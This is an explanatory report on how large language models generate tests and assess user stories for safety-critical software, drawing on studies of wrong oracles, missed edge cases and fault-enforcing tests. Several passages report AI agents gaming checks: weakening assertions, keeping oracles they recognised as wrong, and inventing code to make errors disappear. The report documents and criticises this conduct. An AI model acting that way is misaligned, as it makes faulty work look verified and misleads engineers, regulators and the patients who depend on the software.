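# Reliability of Large Language Models for Generating Tests and Assessing User Stories in Safety-Critical Software

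## What do tests and user stories do in safety-critical software?

Safety-critical software can injure or kill people if it fails. It helps fly aircraft, controls car brakes and regulates the flow of intravenous drugs. Before it is used, its makers usually have to show an authority what the software should do, what could go wrong and why they believe it works. Tests provide much of that evidence, but a test is only useful if someone has first written down what the software should do.

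Large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text or code on request, now do part of this work. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) maps 130 articles on their use in testing. In those articles, models write test inputs, expected results, and whole tests for single functions or complete systems. This is attractive because testing takes 15% to 80% of a project's budget, according to estimates the paper cites. Models also rate and rewrite requirements, including user stories, the short informal requirements that many software teams start from. How much a mistake matters depends on how the output is used.

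### From a hazard to a certification file

An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such devices before they go on sale, and its *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) lists ways a pump can hurt people. A kinked tube can block the line and stop the drug from reaching the patient. Careless priming, the step that fills the tube with fluid before use, can leave air in the line, and air that reaches the bloodstream can cause an embolism. The list also includes software problems, such as a wrong alarm threshold, which can keep the pump silent when it should alarm or cause false alarms.

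Each of these is a hazard, a potential source of harm. The manufacturer estimates the risk, decides whether it needs reducing, and if so picks a control. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) ranks designs that remove the danger first, followed by protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. If software triggers the alarm, the control becomes a software requirement. Designers work out how the program will meet it, programmers write the code, and testers check individual units of code, then combined units, then the whole system.

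FDA illustrates the result as a trail of numbered items. Hazard HAZ-XXX leads to requirement SRS-XXX, then to design entry SDS-XXX, and then to a unit test, an integration test and a system test, each with its own number and pass or fail result. Engineers call this traceability. A reviewer can follow the trail forwards to find a hazard that has no control or a requirement that nobody tested, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement. But a link only records which requirement a test belongs to. Someone still has to read both to know whether the test expects the right result, which matters a great deal for generated tests.

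FDA's guidance is not binding, but it recommends fuller "Enhanced" documentation for any device whose software failure could carry a probable risk of death or serious injury, which generally includes infusion pumps. This documentation contains test protocols and reports from all three levels of testing, with expected results, observed results and a verdict for each. The counterpart in civil aviation is DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes what an aircraft project hands over: plans at the start, data tracing requirements to the executable program and back, the verification results, and a closing summary of what the team accomplished. The authority normally reviews the work at four points during the project.

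### The nurse's story and the engineer's requirement

A user story is a short requirement saying who wants what and why. It comes from agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. Consider an invented pump project, whose story reads:

> As a nurse, I want the infusion pump to alarm when line pressure is high, so that I can clear a blockage.

From this story and their list of hazards, the project's engineers derive a formal requirement (also invented, including the number):

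> A running pump shall alarm if pressure is 80 kPa or more or air is detected.

The word "high" in the user story can't be tested because it doesn't set a threshold. If the pump stays silent at 70 kPa, one tester could report a fault and another could accept the behaviour, and both readings would fit the story. The requirement removes this ambiguity by stating that a running pump with no air in the line must alarm at 80 kPa, so it need not at 79. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) recommends that teams express every requirement in terms that are "measurable or objectively verifiable".

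The requirement also covers air in the line, which the nurse never mentioned. That hazard comes from the hazard list, so a team that drew its tests from the story alone would never check for it. The requirement is testable but still incomplete, because it sets no limit on how soon the alarm must sound, although FDA lists "time to occlusion alarm" among the specifications that a manufacturer should compare with those of an earlier pump.

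A precise number in a requirement can still be wrong. Regulators separate verification, which checks that the output of each development phase meets the requirements that went into it, from validation, which checks that the specification fits what users need. If 80 kPa were too high a threshold for newborns, the invented pump could pass every test of its requirement and still be unsafe for them.

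Acceptance criteria sit between a user story and its tests, and state the conditions that must hold for the story to count as delivered. In the usual format, described in *ReqEvolve* (2026), a criterion for the pump would read "Given a running pump, when line pressure reaches 80 kPa, then the alarm sounds." *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) recommends at least one criterion for every story, and a developer or tester then has to confirm that the software meets it. Stories can be judged with checklists such as INVEST and the Quality User Story framework (QUS), but *ReqEvolve* reports no known established quality framework for acceptance criteria.

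Regulated teams do not have to give up stories. FDA accepts "well elaborated stories" among the forms that software requirements can take in a submission. What the teams add is structure around them:

- In Umer's avionics project, which built flight control software, user stories served as the high-level requirements of DO-178C. Each story had to pass twice. Two system engineers and a pilot judged if the function worked, and certification specialists judged if the evidence met the standard. A story counted as done only after the team had broken it into low-level requirements, coded it, tested it, measured coverage and updated the trace data.
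- Stirbu and Mikkonen (2021), in *Introducing Traceability in GitHub for Medical Software Development*, built a prototype on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. User needs and requirements become labelled entries, and each test scenario carries the number of the requirement it checks.
- In the car industry, the engineers in *Agile Islands in a Waterfall Environment* (2021) agreed that every story should state whether it needs tracing. They had found that keeping the links up to date took a lot of effort and slowed them down.

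Umer reports full compliance with DO-178C at its strictest level, but this is one company's account of one agile project, and other avionics teams may well work differently.

### What a test contains and how people score it

A test case consists of inputs, starting conditions and an expected result. For the pump, a tester might start an infusion, raise the pressure to 80 kPa with no air in the line, and expect an alarm. FDA treats the expected result as essential to a test case, and that result has to come from an existing specification.

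The test oracle determines whether an observed result is correct. In most tests, the oracle is the stated expected result, but a person or a language model can also judge the output. A wrong oracle is an expected result that contradicts the intended behaviour, such as silence at 80 kPa.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) sorts 83 studies by what their oracles base verdicts on: a written specification, the existing code, or only what the model learned in training. An oracle based on the code treats the code's current behavior as correct, so it can catch a later change but misses a fault that is already there. Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust a verdict, but their argument is conceptual and they measured no error rates. They also allow that a defective specification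 can be a worse guide than a well-validated program.

Safety rules strongly favor requirements-based tests, which testers derive from what the software must do, not from its code. DO-178C calls for such tests at every level where failure would affect safety, and the FDA recommends that expected results in system tests come from the software requirements.

Structural coverage is the share of code elements, such as statements or branches, that the tests execute. Suppose the pump's programmer typed "more than 80" where the requirement has "80 or more". Tests at 90 and 20 kPa could execute every statement and both branches of the alarm decision without revealing the fault. The FDA noted in 2002 that testing all of a program's functions and code does not mean the program is correct.

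Mutation score is the share of small artificial changes to the code that make at least one test fail. A tool might take a correct version of the pump program, change "80 or more" to "more than 80", and run the tests again. The tests at 90 and 20 kPa still pass, so the change survives and lowers the score, but a test at exactly 80 kPa would catch it.

An assurance level is the rigour a standard requires according to the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C has levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Umer counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Level D has no coverage target. Tests must cover every statement at level C and every decision at B, and at A they must achieve MC/DC, which means showing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. Car makers use ISO 26262, whose levels run in the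 opposite order, with ASIL D the strictest and ASIL A the least strict.

### Where a language model can enter

In the pump project a model could rate the nurse's story, rewrite it as a requirement, draft test cases, or turn those drafts into test code that a computer can run. Its errors fall on one of two sides. A false alarm reports a problem where there is none, and it costs time. A false approval reports that all is well where there is a fault, and so it hides the fault. (A pump that sounds for no reason is a separate matter; FDA calls that a nuisance alarm.) These invented cases show how each could arise:

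| The model's task | False alarm | False approval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the story | Marks a clear story as vague, and the team discusses it again | Marks "high" as clear, and the programmer and the tester each choose a threshold |
| Rewriting the story | Adds a condition no one needs, and a sound pump fails to meet it | Turns "high" into 120 kPa, a number with no basis in the hazard analysis |
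| Drafting test cases | Expects an alarm at 79 kPa, and a correct pump fails | Leaves out air in the line, and a dead air sensor goes unnoticed |
| Writing test code | Calls a function that does not exist, and the test cannot run | Runs the pump but never checks the alarm, and the test passes whatever happens |

Errors near the top of the table spread further. If the requirement has the wrong number and nobody checks it against the hazard analysis, the programmer will build an alarm at 120 kPa, the tester will expect the same, and the trail from hazard to passing test will have no gap. Broken test code, by contrast, is usually obvious the first time someone runs it.

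A test with a wrong oracle can fail on correct code or pass on faulty code. Suppose a generated test checks that the pump stays silent at exactly 80 kPa, when it should alarm. If the code is correct, the pump alarms and the test fails. An engineer then loses an hour finding out that the test was wrong or, worse, trusts the test and changes the code to match. If the code has the "more than 80" fault, the test passes. It will fail once someone corrects the code, which makes it a fault-enforcing test. A test that checks for the alarm at 80 kPa is fault-revealing, because it fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code.

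This is also why the obvious checks on generated tests can mislead. Developers of test generators typically judge tests by whether they pass and cover the changed code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with incorrect expectations will both pass on faulty code and cover it, so the test scores well.

False alarms waste time, and they can also make real ones easier to ignore. FDA lists nuisance alarms among the reasons pump users miss or ignore real alarms, and engineers would probably respond the same way to tests that often raise false alarms. But a false alarm at least gives someone a chance to check the result, while a false approval goes into the file as evidence. A team that wants to rely on a model's output without checking it by hand may first have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable for that use.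 In a system test report, FDA counts a test as passed when the actual result is acceptably equivalent to the expected one. If a model wrote "no alarm" as the expected result at 80 kPa and the faulty pump stays silent, the report records a pass.

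## How often are generated tests broken, wrong or incomplete?

Generated tests go wrong in three ways: a test may not run, it may have a wrong oracle, or the suite may leave out an important case, such as air in the pump's line. If the code is right, the first two problems usually show up as failures when the team runs the suite, but a missing case causes no failure.

Many studies combine broken, wrong and incomplete tests into one failure rate. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately, using a scoring method called BlindSpotEval and a set of Java functions called ObligBench. The set contains 895 complex functions and 700 simple ones, all from a large archive of licensed source code. The complex functions are in the top 5% on at least one of two complexity measures and have a median length of 35 lines, compared with three for the simple ones. Each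 function is self-contained, so a model can test it without knowing the rest of a project.

Four models wrote tests for the complex functions: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google, and two models whose weights anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B. Each worked under four prompting strategies:

- Zero-shot: the model sees the function and writes the tests in one go.
- Intention-planning: the model first plans which behaviour, inputs and exceptions to test. (An exception is the error signal a program raises when it cannot carry on normally.)
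- Mutation-feedback: after planning and writing, the model gets one chance to improve its tests, with a summary of the small artificial changes to the code that they failed to detect.
- Panta: an existing tool runs the model in a loop of writing and repairing tests, here with a single repair.

Four models, each using four strategies on 895 functions, generated 14,320 tests. Each test is a whole file that can hold many test cases, so the percentages are shares of files.

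### Tests that do not run

| What happened | Files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Ran and passed | 10,329 | 72.1% |
| Did not compile | 1,437 | 10.0% |
| Crashed, hung or failed in some other way | 761 | 5.3% |
| Ran, but had a wrong oracle | 623 | 4.4% |
| Contained only a placeholder | 1,073 | 7.5% |
| Unclassified | 97 | 0.7% |

Shi and colleagues report that 19.7% of the tests failed to execute successfully, counting compilation failures, crashes and wrong oracles. This figure excludes placeholder files, all from Panta, which they removed before scoring. The only check in these files is that true is true, so they can compile, run and pass no matter what the code does. A team that simply counted passing tests would keep them, and they would look like evidence in a certification file.

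One very weak model, Qwen3-Coder, also raises the average. It produced unusable files 65.3% of the time, against 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Gemini and 17.5% for Gemma. Without Qwen3-Coder, the overall share of unusable files falls from 27.9% to 15.4%. Prompting had a smaller effect. Planning cut the share from 32.7% to 21.5%, but mutation feedback brought it back up to 26.6%. Panta's share was 30.7%, and nearly all of those files were placeholders.

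Results on whole projects can be much worse. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, asked three models to test all 393 classes in six open-source Java projects and let them repair their tests up to five times. When the models worked through the code method by method, 82% of the test cases compiled and only 59% passed. Code in a real project depends on other code, which a test has to import, set up or imitate, so this study is probably closer to everyday work than ObligBench. Sometimes the models invented extra classes to make an error go away instead of fixing the broken test.

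These rates are already an improvement. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, cites an evaluation in which build success began at 7.1% to 36.0%, depending on the model and prompt. *TAM-Eval* (2026), which studies the maintenance of existing tests, reports that syntax errors are now rare and that most invalid outputs instead fail when they run.

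Coding agents have nearly eliminated broken tests. An agent is a model that can open files and run commands, so it can run its own tests and fix the ones that break. In *TestEvo-Bench*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) evaluated agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 746 tasks, each of which asked for tests of a change to a Java program. At most 2.3% of the tests failed to compile and 0.4% failed when run. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) had three agents write test suites for 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, and fewer than 0.2% of the tests were invalid.

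A test that runs can still be useless. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, 17% to 20% of the tests passed on the program both before and after the change, so they would still pass if someone undid the change.

### Tests with a wrong expected result

In BlindSpotEval, 623 of 14,320 files (4.4%) had wrong oracles. Among files that held a real test and compiled, the rate was 5.3%. Wrong oracles accounted for 15.6% of all 3,991 unusable files. Because that total includes placeholders, multiplying 15.6% by the 19.7% of tests that failed to execute gives an overall rate that is too low, about 3%.

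Shi and colleagues assumed every function was correct and called an oracle wrong if it disagreed with the code. On the pump program with the "more than 80" fault, they would have counted the correct test at exactly 80 kPa as a wrong oracle because it fails, and missed the incorrect test that expects silence because it passes. The true rate of wrong oracles could therefore be higher or lower than 4.4%. Measuring how often tests accept faulty code requires programs with known faults.

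Better prompting did not eliminate the problem. The most common failure was a crash with zero-shot prompts, and a wrong oracle (the result a test expects) with planning and with mutation feedback. Models seem to have particular trouble when the expected result must be calculated. Chu and colleagues describe an experiment on a checksum routine, which computes a number used to detect corrupted data. The generated tests executed every statement of the routine, but none of their assertions were correct.

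More recent models do not look very different on this measure. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents a detailed written specification of each of 165 command-line programs, but not the programs themselves, and ran the resulting tests on a reference version of each program. There, 3.9% of the tests by Claude Opus 5 and 5.7% of those by GPT-6 Astra failed. These figures include crashes as well as wrong oracles, and as with the earlier figures, the standard of correctness is an existing program.

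An agent that has the code can easily avoid a failing test by running the function and recording its output as the expected result. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, warn that feedback from running code can make more tests run while making their oracles less independent of the code.

Pasternak and colleagues found from logs of OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, that the agent kept a bad oracle in 75 of 675 runs (11.1%). Sometimes it preserved behaviour that it had recognised as an error. In other runs it accepted whatever the code returned for malformed input, or weakened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property. Such tests pass, so BlindSpotEval would not count them as wrong. The 11.1% and the 4.4% therefore measure nearly opposite things, and the first is a share of runs while the second is a share of files.

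### Cases that the tests leave out

BlindSpotEval has three measures for the files that ran. Boundary-value adequacy is about inputs. For each input of a function, the method lists values that deserve a test: null (no value at all) for inputs that allow it, empty for texts and lists, zero and negative for numbers, and true and false for yes-or-no inputs. If the code compares the input with a fixed number, the list also includes values below, at and above that number. The score for one input is

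values the tests use ÷ values on the list,

and the score for a function is the average over its inputs.

Suppose the pump's alarm function takes a pressure and compares it with 80 kPa. The list has five entries: zero, a negative number, and values below, at and above 80. Tests at 20 and 90 kPa cover two of the five, so they score 0.4. The score does not depend on the tests' expected results.

The tests covered true and false about 93% of the time. They tried null in only 34.8% of the cases where it applied, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. Null, empty and negative values make up about three quarters of all the values on the lists. Real coverage may be somewhat higher, because the method could not work out the value of 29.3% of the inputs in the tests.

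Control-flow adequacy measures how well assertions check the paths through the code. The method changes one piece of control flow at a time and checks whether an assertion fails. For example, it forces a condition to be always true and then always false, or it empties a catch block, the code that handles an exception. Catch blocks scored 0.100, so in roughly nine cases out of ten the error handling could be removed without any assertion failing. Default branches, which handle every value the code does not list by name, scored 0.312. Even ordinary "if" conditions scored just 0.448, although a condition gets the full score only if the tests detect both changes to it.

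Oracle strength measures how well tests check expected results. The method changes what a function returns or which exception it raises, and again counts only the changes that make an assertion fail. The scores were much better, at 0.842 for returned values and 0.625 for exceptions. The tests did poorly on objects with the wrong contents, catching 53 of 163 changes. But this measure covers only code that the tests reached, so a suite's score doesn't drop if it never triggers an exception.

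Together, the scores suggest that the models' tests check ordinary results fairly well and mostly use ordinary inputs. Shi and colleagues note that tests written by people have the same bias.

Mutation feedback led models to try null much more often but only slightly improved their scores on catch blocks. GPT-5.4 tried null in 33% of applicable cases with a zero-shot prompt and in 69% with feedback, and Gemini went from 31% to 66%. On catch blocks, GPT-5.4 still scored only 13% with feedback, and Gemma went from 1% to 10%. This is probably because a test can pass null to a function in one word, but to reach a catch block it may have to make a file, a network connection or another part of the program fail at the right moment.

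To test whether these gaps close in simpler code, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Gemma on the 700 simple functions. Negative and empty inputs were still among the least covered, so complexity alone does not explain the gap. Null inputs were covered better, but only 74 inputs in the whole set could be null. The simple functions had no catch blocks, so the comparison could not cover error handling.

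### Why the missing cases matter more in safety-critical software

In ObligBench, only about a fifth of the complex functions and 7% of the simple ones involve exceptions. In much everyday software, a bad error handler causes at worst a confusing message or a lost page.

Much of an infusion pump's safety depends on code that runs only when something has gone wrong, such as the alarms for a blocked line or air in the line and the response to a failed sensor. If generated tests concentrate on normal operation, they will mostly skip this code, even though they may cover most of the program.

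This argument is based on how such systems work, and none of these studies tested it on safety-critical code. The catch-block score does not carry over directly, because many embedded devices run software written in C, which has no exceptions and usually reports errors through return values and range checks. The results for null and negative inputs are probably a better guide, since a failed pressure sensor may well deliver no reading or an impossible one.

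A real project might also get better results, because Shi and colleagues gave the models only the code and some basic information about the task. A pump team would give them the requirement too, and "or air is detected" is hard to overlook when it is written down.

In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, agents wrote tests from a specification alone. The researchers prepared an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, each with one seeded fault that broke a single requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the faults and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%. The other four models' tests each caught less than 40%.

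In a typical miss, a program was supposed to accept several files at once, but the faulty version ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol did not catch the fault because it had tested the command with only one file. Vague wording was not the main cause of the misses. When Sol could also try things out on a working copy of the program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults it caught hardly changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Pooling the tests of three models did not help much either, as all three missed 41% of the faults.

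Pasternak and colleagues got a more favourable result. They had another model list the important edge cases for each of their 240 projects and judge which of them the tests included. The agents' tests included 72% to 89% of these cases, compared with 46% for the projects' own human-written tests. The agents did worse on C++, a common language for embedded software, and their lead over the human-written tests narrowed on larger projects.

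The two results are compatible. Pasternak and colleagues compared agents' tests with the existing tests in open-source projects, and checked only whether an edge case was present. Egashira and colleagues compared agents' tests with a reference suite that catches every seeded fault by design. They had no human testers, so their figures cannot show that agents are worse than people. An agent can easily beat the average open-source project and still miss half of the broken requirements. The second comparison is more relevant to a safety case.

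### Older models in the studies, newer models in use

Research on generated tests lags well behind the models people use. The "newer" models that Konstantinou and colleagues tested in a January 2026 paper were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Reviews lag too. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers 105 papers up to March 2025, before any of the agents described above existed in their present form. Chu and colleagues go up to July 2026, but they caution that each reported result is tied to a model version, a prompt, a set of programs and a date.

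The most recent models in these studies include Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, both from September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the error rates here may not hold for current ones.

Trends are easier to judge when one team tests several model generations in the same way. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1% of the seeded faults, up from 37.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of valid tests stayed at 94%. The newer model therefore missed fewer cases, but its tests were wrong or broken just as often. By contrast, *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) found a smaller share of critically flawed tests from newer models in a single Python project. Reviewers flagged 10.3% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, and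 3.7% of those by Opus 4.6 and later. Two such comparisons are too few for a forecast, and neither involved safety-critical software.

Comparing results across studies is even riskier. The gap between the 34.8% for null inputs and the agents' 72% to 89% for edge cases may not be due to better models, because the agents could run their tests, worked on whole projects and were judged by a model on a different list of cases. Settings also affect results. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of the seeded faults at low reasoning effort and 46.5% at very high effort, a bigger gap than the one between Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

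The documents a team supplies may matter more than any of this. Egashira and colleagues refined their specifications until they were far more detailed than ordinary documentation. When they gave Sol the developers' own documentation instead for 30 of the programs, the share of seeded faults its tests caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

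## Do generated tests expose faults already in the code or accept them?

A model that tests the pump code with the "more than 80" fault needs an expected result for exactly 80 kPa. The test will expose the fault if the model takes that result from the requirement, but if the model takes it from the code, the test will pass with the fault present and fail once someone fixes it.

### The oracle problem

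Testers often find it hard to tell whether a program's output is right, which they call the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal explain it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function answers "no" for 1900, a tester can check that answer against the calendar rule. For most programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

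EvoSuite, an older test generator for Java that uses no language model, runs the code and records whatever it returns as the expected result, so its tests accept existing faults and catch only later changes. A language model could do better because it can also use comments, names and documents that explain what the code is for.

Among the approaches to oracle generation that Augusto and colleagues mapped, 75% put the program under test in the prompt, 30% included a specification and 20% included documentation. If the prompt contains only code, the model's only description of the behaviour is the code it is supposed to check. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) add in *On the risk of coding before testing* that models generate each piece of text based on everything before it, so a fault in the prompt can influence every expected result that follows.

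### A fault in a function that compares text

The Java library Apache Commons Lang once had a fault in StringUtils.equals, which checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The fault is Lang 14 in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Java can store text as a String or as an editable StringBuilder. The faulty function used the first object's own comparison method. A String's method compares the characters, but a StringBuilder's only checks whether both are the same object in memory, so two separate builders containing "test" count as different.

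*ChatUniTest* (2023) presents a tool that uses a language model to write Java tests, and shows the test it generated for this faulty function. The first three assertions below come from that test, and the fourth is invented:

| Assertion | On the faulty code | On the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Two Strings containing "test" are equal | Passes | Passes |
| Builders containing "test" and "Test" differ | Passes | Passes |
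| Two builders containing "test" are equal | Fails | Passes |
| Two builders containing "test" differ | Passes | Fails |

The third assertion is fault-revealing and the fourth is fault-enforcing. A model could produce the fourth by tracing the code correctly, so reading the code more carefully would not prevent it. ChatUniTest's model probably got the right answer because the function's name, "equals", indicates what it should do. The corrected version may also have been in the model's training data, since the library is open source.

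### Faults seeded in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, by Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, examines how often generated tests expose existing faults and how often they accept them. It simulates a developer who introduces a fault, asks a model for tests and accepts the tests without checking them. The October 2026 experiment uses 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from the history of the Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

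1. The researchers made 60,780 small changes to the code around these pull requests, such as swapping one comparison for another or altering a constant. Each change is a seeded fault.
2. They dropped every fault that the project's own tests caught, because developers would have noticed it before accepting the pull request.
3. They gave a model both the correct and the faulty function, and up to eight attempts to write a test that tells them apart. If it never succeeded, they dropped the fault, which might not affect the program's behaviour at all.
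4. For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a test. It received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between the two, but never the correct code. It had up to six turns to make the test pass and reach the changed lines.
5. The researchers ran the resulting 16,416 tests on both the faulty and the correct code.

| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
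|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests clearly outnumbered fault-revealing ones, by at least 3.5 to 1 in every project, although the exact shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for fault-enforcing tests in SciPy runs from 8.4% to 26.2%). In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one test enforced a seeded fault.

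In one SciPy pull request, the seeded fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function in its default way raised an error. The generated test asserted that this error should occur. A developer would probably find that odd, but would have to read the test to notice it. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests checked for an exception.

The 8% to 17% range applies only to tests written for faulty code. If a team's code is mostly correct, a much smaller share of all its tests will enforce faults, but the team won't know which functions those tests belong to.

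### Why the usual tools discard the useful tests

Test generators usually accept a test only if it passes on the code they were given, and otherwise repair or discard it. A test that reveals a fault in that code has to fail, so this rule removes every fault-revealing test. Charoosaei and colleagues found such tests only because they kept tests that were still failing after the sixth turn. Under the usual rule, the top row of the table would be all zeros. Among the tests that would have remained, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas were fault-enforcing.

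The tool could instead show failing tests to an engineer, but most would be false alarms. In the same data, 5,389 tests failed on the faulty code, and only 626 of them, about one in nine, revealed the fault. The rest also failed on the correct code. The proportion of useful failures would be lower in a real project, because most changes contain no fault. A safety-critical team may still want engineers to review the failing tests, since discarding them all would also discard the ones that reveal faults.

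### How long fault-enforcing tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-enforcing tests through each project's later pull requests, putting the same fault back into the code each time. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of 2,480 tests began to catch their fault. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

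Such persistence isn't very surprising, because a test stays the same until someone edits it. The experiment doesn't show how long a real fault would survive once users complained about it, but it suggests that ordinary development will not remove these tests. When someone finally fixes the fault, the test fails, and the team has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. In a certified project, that test might by then have a requirement number and a long record of passes, which would make the correct fix look wrong.

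### What seeded faults can and cannot show

Seeded faults come with a known correct version, so researchers can sort thousands of tests without relying on anyone's judgement. Some are also realistic slips, like the pump's "more than 80".

Small changes to existing code rarely imitate other real faults, such as a forgotten check for air in the line or the wrong choice of algorithm. Charoosaei and colleagues examined the fault-revealing tests and found that many had caught obvious, unrealistic faults. The researchers had also kept only faults that a model could detect. Both facts suggest that generated tests would reveal real faults even less often than 2.4% to 4.8% of the time.

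The experiment used only one small model, from October 2025. A stronger model might detect more faults, or it might just be better at making its tests pass.

### Does the faulty code itself mislead the model?

Generated tests could miss faults because testing is hard. To find out whether seeing the code causes a model to miss them, researchers have to compare the tests the same model writes with and without access to the code.

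In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the tests that 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, generated from correct and incorrect code for short programming tasks. When the prompt contained the task description and a correct program, 73.9% of the tests were right. When the program was incorrect, 47.1% were right. The description alone gave about 72%, so adding correct code made little difference, but adding incorrect code lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

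The models detected 13.5% of real bugs when given the correct code and 7.1% when given the faulty code. Huang and colleagues kept only the 41 of 993 real tasks on which the models produced any correct tests. The gap between the two rates is informative, but neither rate describes an ordinary project.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked four models to judge assertions instead of writing them. The tests came from 24 Java repositories. Given the full class with its documentation, GPT-4o-mini accepted correct assertions 60% of the time when the code was correct and 47% of the time when it contained a seeded fault. The other three models' acceptance rates fell by 7 to 16 percentage points.

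Replacing meaningful test and variable names with labels such as "test0" and "var0" also cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5% to 47.1% on a separate set of developer-written tests. This fits the StringUtils case, where the function's name revealed its purpose.

The clearest comparison comes from *On the risk of coding before testing*, published in July 2026. Konstantinou and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to short Python tasks, and kept only wrong solutions whose faults were not too easy to detect. The models' tests caught about 25% of the faults when they worked from the task description in a fresh conversation, but about 14% when they wrote the tests right after the faulty code in the same conversation. A developer who asks an assistant for a function and then for its tests is in the second situation.

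Tests based on both the description and the code caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Neither adding the description nor asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests raised fault detection to the level of the description-only tests.

Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty and correct programs behave differently. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to do so, but they caught the most faults. So the models that had the code often picked inputs that could expose the fault, but seem to have written the wrong expected result.

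### When faulty code contains the right answer

In one experiment, however, models often exposed faults already in the code. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) removed the expected results from tests that expose 36 real Java bugs, then asked two models to fill in the missing assertions without mentioning that there was a bug. In the best set-up, GPT-4o-mini had the whole faulty class and a few example assertions, and wrote fault-revealing assertions 74% of the time. Across all set-ups, adding the faulty class raised the average from 41% to 54%.

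The conditions were very favourable. Each test already contained an input that triggers the bug, and finding such an input is a large part of the work. The code also came with comments. One bug was in jsoup, a library for handling web pages, in a function that copies a list of permitted page elements. The function's comment described the result as a "deep copy", meaning one fully independent of the original, but the copy still shared data with it. The test changed the original and then read the copy. A reader who trusted the comment would know that the copy should not have changed, whatever the code did.

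Comments and names therefore work as a small specification inside the code that a model can use to find faults, but they can be wrong, out of date or missing. Bodicoat and colleagues used only faulty code in their prompts, so their results don't show how often the same models would raise false alarms about correct code.

### Expected results from requirements

If faulty code misleads models, the natural remedy is to give them the requirements instead. Safety standards also call for expected results to come from requirements. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) tested this approach on ten real bugs from Commons Lang, the library with the StringUtils fault. For each bug, they compared the faulty and fixed versions, described the intended behaviour in everyday language, and wrote a reference oracle by hand. They then gave five models the description and the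 function's outline, but no working code or examples, and asked each model to write a short program that computes the expected result.

| Model | Agreement with the reference oracle | Agreement with the actual program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models agreed more with the reference oracle than with the program, which is the desired result. The differences were small, but the oracle and the program agreed on about 96% of the test cases, so there was little room for larger ones.

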